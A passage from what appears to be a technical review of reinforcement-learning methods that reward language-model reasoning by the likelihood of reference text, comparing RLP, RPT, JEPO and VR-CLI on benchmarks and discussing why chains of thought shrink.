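| Science, greedy | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Science, sampled | 32.1 | 29.8 | 36.7 |
| Published overall average | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Published overall average after post-training | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |

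The mathematics row uses averages recalculated from the individual scores, because the published averages are the sum of five scores divided by six. Correcting this raises the overall averages by 1.6 to 2.4 points but hardly changes RLP's lead.

That lead comes mostly from the science benchmarks, which count twice in the overall average. In mathematics, continued pretraining achieved most of the same improvement and ended 1.2 points behind. In science, it made the model worse, mainly by lowering greedy accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option general-knowledge questions, from 50% to 42%. RLP raised MMLU accuracy from 50% to 56%.

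RLP's gains shrink after post-training but don't disappear, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that they "compound". RLP's lead over continued pretraining falls from 5.2 points to 2.6, and its lead over the original model from 5.7 to 3.2. A lead of this size is still useful if it is reliable, but confirming that would require repeated training runs.

### Larger models

The largest improvement was on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a version that had seen 19.8 trillion tokens and trained it with RLP on another 250 million. It averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the version that had completed ordinary pretraining on 20 trillion tokens.

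After identical post-training, the averages were 68.1% and 65.3%, so the lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The individual results were mixed. Before post-training, the RLP model scored lower than the other model on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems (57.2% against 70.6%), and slightly lower on MATH-500. After post-training, it led on both, but its average on sampled science answers was two points lower.

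Part of the initial improvement may have come from learning to finish with a readable answer. In another experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a much earlier version of the same model, trained on only 4 trillion tokens. Before RLP, that version scored 11.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. RLP raised its score on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, from 29.6% to 81.4%, but its MMLU score only to 13.1%. Post-training also teaches a model how to present its answers, which would explain why so much of RLP's lead on the finished 12-billion-parameter model disappeared.

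RLP also raised the average of Qwen3-14B-Base from 60.7% to 65.0%, but this experiment had no comparison with continued pretraining.

### Equal compute and different kinds of text

Writing sixteen chains per document takes far more compute than reading the document once, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave ordinary next-token prediction more data to compensate. They trained one copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with RLP on 170 million tokens of mathematical and general reasoning questions, and another with next-token prediction on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many. The RLP model averaged 43.4%, the next-token prediction model 38.0%, and the original model 34.2%.

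The figure of 6 billion is roughly the total for sixteen full-length chains on each of 102,400 documents, counting the document's text again with each chain. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this a strict upper limit, because generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. However, RLP also trains on the chains it generates, so it uses compute for both. On the other hand, many chains may have stopped short of full length. The two runs used roughly comparable compute, and a moderate mismatch probably wouldn't explain a lead of 5.3 points.

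The kind of text made little difference. With 170 million tokens from each source, the average was 42.1% for web pages, 41.7% for academic papers, 41.6% for mathematics textbooks and 41.4% for competition problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that RLP can extract a reasoning signal from almost any text. But much of the improvement may come from something the model learns in every run, such as writing an orderly chain and then returning to the text. Training with the same prompts but random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

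RLP also lowered perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 5.8 to 4.5, a gain of about 0.26 nats per token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the model's chains of thought. If the model wrote chains before predicting the articles' tokens, this is the improvement RLP trains for. The gain is harder to explain if the model predicted the tokens directly, because RLP never trains it to predict the text's own tokens.

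### How long the chains need to be

The maximum chain length mattered more than any other setting that Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied.

| Maximum chain length in tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, no RLP | 34.0 |
| 64 | 11.5 |
| 256 | 14.1 |
| 512 | 24.7 |
| 1,024 | 38.9 |
| 2,048 | 42.2 |
| 4,096 | 42.2 |

When chains of thought were limited to 512 tokens or fewer, RLP made the model much worse than no training. At 64 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 48% to 1%. A model that practises only very short chains may learn to stop reasoning too early to solve competition problems, even though short chains are enough for predicting a word. If the same limit applied during testing, the low scores could simply mean that the model ran out of tokens.

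The number of chains per document mattered much less. Average accuracy was 41.4% with four chains, 42.2% with sixteen and 41.8% with thirty-two.

### A graded reward against a 0-or-1 reward

Comparing RLP with continued pretraining can't show whether the graded reward matters, because the two methods differ in too many ways. Dong and colleagues' Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) is a closer comparison. In RPT, the model also reasons about the next token, but then states a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the real continuation and ends at one of the continuation's token boundaries, and 0 otherwise.

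Dong and colleagues applied RPT to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on competition problems and their solutions, and used a smaller model to skip tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest test positions, the original model predicted 20.4% of tokens correctly without reasoning but only 1.4% after reasoning. RPT raised accuracy after reasoning to 23.8%. Most of this gain only made up for the harm from reasoning, leaving a benefit of about three points over the original model's direct prediction. Some of that benefit could come from familiarity with this kind of text.

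Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with both methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| What they kept equal | Training text | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Competition mathematics | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| Compute, by matching the number of rewarded tokens | Mathematical and general reasoning questions | 35.7 | 42.9 |

With equal input tokens, RPT had an advantage because it rewarded many tokens per document and RLP rewarded only one. RLP still scored 1.7 points higher, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. RLP averaged 49.6% on the competition mathematics problems in this comparison and 46.5% on the same problems in another of the paper's experiments, which may have used different settings.

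The second difference is much larger. RPT hardly improved on the original model, which scored 34% to 35%. A 0-or-1 reward gives no training signal when the predictions in a group are all right or all wrong. If the model predicts a token correctly 1% or 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. A log-probability reward still differs between the chains in such groups, so it should require less careful selection of tokens.

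The comparison favours RLP as a whole method, but it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the graded reward, because the two methods differ in other ways too. RPT requires the model to state its prediction in a set format, and its update trains the prediction as well as the chain. RLP measures the probability of the real next token, whatever the model would have predicted, and trains only the chain. RPT normally selects uncertain tokens, while RLP chooses them at random. Dong and colleagues designed RPT for a model that could already reason, and left training from an ordinary base model to future work.

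Dong and colleagues also tried graded rewards, which did about as well as 0-or-1 rewards. But they graded each wrong prediction by the probability the model gave that prediction, so a confident mistake could earn almost as much as a correct prediction. This is nearly the opposite of rewarding confidence in the real next token, as RLP does, so the result is weak evidence about RLP.

### Chains disappear when answers are long

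RLP scores one token at a time, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested log-probability rewards on whole answers that no program can check. They used the two 3-billion-parameter models from their mathematics experiments, with about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 answers to general instructions, such as requests to explain or write something. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers without a chain of thought.

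| Model and data | Perplexity before training | Log-probability reward | Supervised fine-tuning | Chain length before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 to 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 to 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 to 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 to 17 |

The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, but only by eliminating the reasoning. Qwen wrote almost nothing before its proofs, since the chain lengths include formatting tokens and an empty chain counts as five tokens. The method had become supervised fine-tuning, because its update also trains the model to give the reference answer.

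Rewarding mean token probability, as RLPR does, gave slightly worse results, and the chains of thought also shrank, to between 9 and 15 tokens. Rewarding sequence probability, as VeriFree does, barely changed perplexity on proofs, because the probability of a whole proof is practically zero.

For many instructions, losing the chain of thought may be the right outcome. A model does not need to reason at length before giving three tips for staying healthy, and a reward for useful reasoning should not encourage it to. The result for proofs is more surprising, because finding a proof normally takes a lot of thought.

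Scoring a proof is easier than finding one, however, because the model is given the reference proof up to each token it has to predict. By the tenth line, the model already has nine correct lines, so a chain written before the first line may add little. The chain can even make the reference proof harder to predict if it outlines a different valid proof. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts the wording of one proof, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test whether the models wrote better proofs.

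### Explanations and attempted remedies

Kwiatkowski and colleagues partly explain why the chains began to shrink. Before training, they generated 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and compared chain length with the log-probability of the reference answer. Across all the proof problems, longer chains had very slightly higher log-probabilities, but within a single problem they had lower ones on average. Group-relative training compares only chains for the same problem, so it favoured the shorter ones.

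In short-answer mathematics, chains also shrank at first but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why chains did not recover with long answers. They hypothesize that useful long chains take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped, but note that this would not explain why chains in short-answer mathematics shrank under log-probability rewards but not under probability rewards. They also suggest that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, but needs a written chain for a short answer because there is little room for such reasoning.

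They tried three remedies:

- A penalty for moving away from the original model kept the chains longer, but made the reference answers less probable.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum chain length had the same drawback. They tried minimums from 100 to 500 tokens, and set the penalty to offset roughly what the model had gained by shortening its chains.
- A "warm start" first trained Llama to give the reference proofs after chains that the original model had written, without training the chains themselves. Later chains then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

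The warm start is the most informative of these. It indicates that the chains shrank partly because the model wasn't used to answering after a chain of thought, but removing that obstacle didn't make the chains useful.

Subtracting a direct-answer score would not have helped either, because that score cancels within a group. RLPR's clipping might have helped, because it gives zero reward to every chain that is worse than direct answering. Shortening a harmful chain would then not raise its reward, but the model also wouldn't learn from these chains how to write better ones.

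### JEPO's longer training

Tang and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result on proofs with their method JEPO. It resembles the log-probability method, including the supervised training on the reference answer, but pools the chains before taking the logarithm. For n chains z₁ to zₙ and reference answer a*, it aims to increase

log [(1/n) Σᵢ P(a* | x, zᵢ)].

By Jensen's inequality, the pooled value is never lower than the average of the separate log-probabilities. One chain that makes the answer likely can keep it high even if the others fail.

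Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on proofs with JEPO, both assigned a higher likelihood to unseen proofs than models of the same size trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. The final likelihood was also higher with JEPO.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO on their smaller models and found no such advantage. After training, the chains were only 14 to 34 tokens long. They attribute the difference mainly to training time, since Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The larger models may also have helped. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps only late in training. But JEPO generates several chains for each proof, so it uses much more compute than supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data.

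Tang and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 mathematics questions with mixed answers. Their automatic checker could not verify at least 40% of these answers. Outcome-only training did slightly better according to the checker. When a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected, JEPO improved faster and ended slightly higher, especially on the uncheckable questions. A combined method, which used JEPO only when none of the sampled answers passed the checker, did well on both measures.

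Perhaps the most practical use for a log-probability reward is to score answers against the reference where the checker doesn't work, and keep the checker elsewhere. A judge's assessment of the answers the model wrote is better evidence than likelihood alone, although the judge could make mistakes.

### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) applies a likelihood reward to fiction, which is even harder to check than a proof. Its method, VR-CLI, rewards reasoning that makes the real next chapter of a book more likely, so unlabelled books can serve as training data.

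The real chapter is only one of many good continuations, so a plan with a better plot twist than the author's could earn a lower reward than a conventional plan. The reward favours predicting what the author wrote, which is related to writing well but is a different skill.

Tang and colleagues describe VR-CLI as similar to their single-chain method without the supervised training on the reference answer. When they removed this training from JEPO, the likelihood of unseen proofs levelled off at a worse value. They suggest that a chain for a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write out the details. This may matter less for fiction if the aim is to learn to plan. Their experiment measured the likelihood of proofs, so it does not show that VR-CLI produces worse stories.

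### Why RLP's chains might survive

RLP uses nearly the same reward as the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, because the direct-answer score cancels in RLP. But RLP produced models that reason better, while the models in those experiments stopped reasoning. Several differences between the two setups could explain this.

The distance between the chain and the text it has to predict may matter most. RLP's model writes a new chain immediately before the rewarded token, with all the preceding text as context, so the chain can address that one prediction. A chain written before a long answer has to remain useful for hundreds of tokens, and it becomes less relevant as the answer supplies more context.

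RLP also trains only the chain, so the model can't directly learn the wording of the text. With long answers, the supervised part of the update steadily improves the answer whether or not the chain helps. If chains are a hindrance at the start, the model can raise its score fastest by dropping them and learning the wording directly.

The scale of training also differed greatly. Each RLP update used 8,192 chains (sixteen for each of 512 documents), while each update in the long-answer experiments used 32 (four for each of eight questions). With so few chains, noise could easily hide a small benefit from good reasoning, while the general advantage of shorter chains would still be detectable. JEPO's better results with larger batches and longer training fit this explanation.

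Finally, the two groups measured success differently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues mostly tested their models on questions with checkable answers, where a chain is clearly useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well their models predicted proofs and instruction answers. A model could improve on either measure without improving on the other. A more direct test of whether gain rewards can teach reasoning where no checker exists would be to train a model on proofs with RLP's method, using a new chain before each randomly chosen token, and then have experts grade the proofs it writes.
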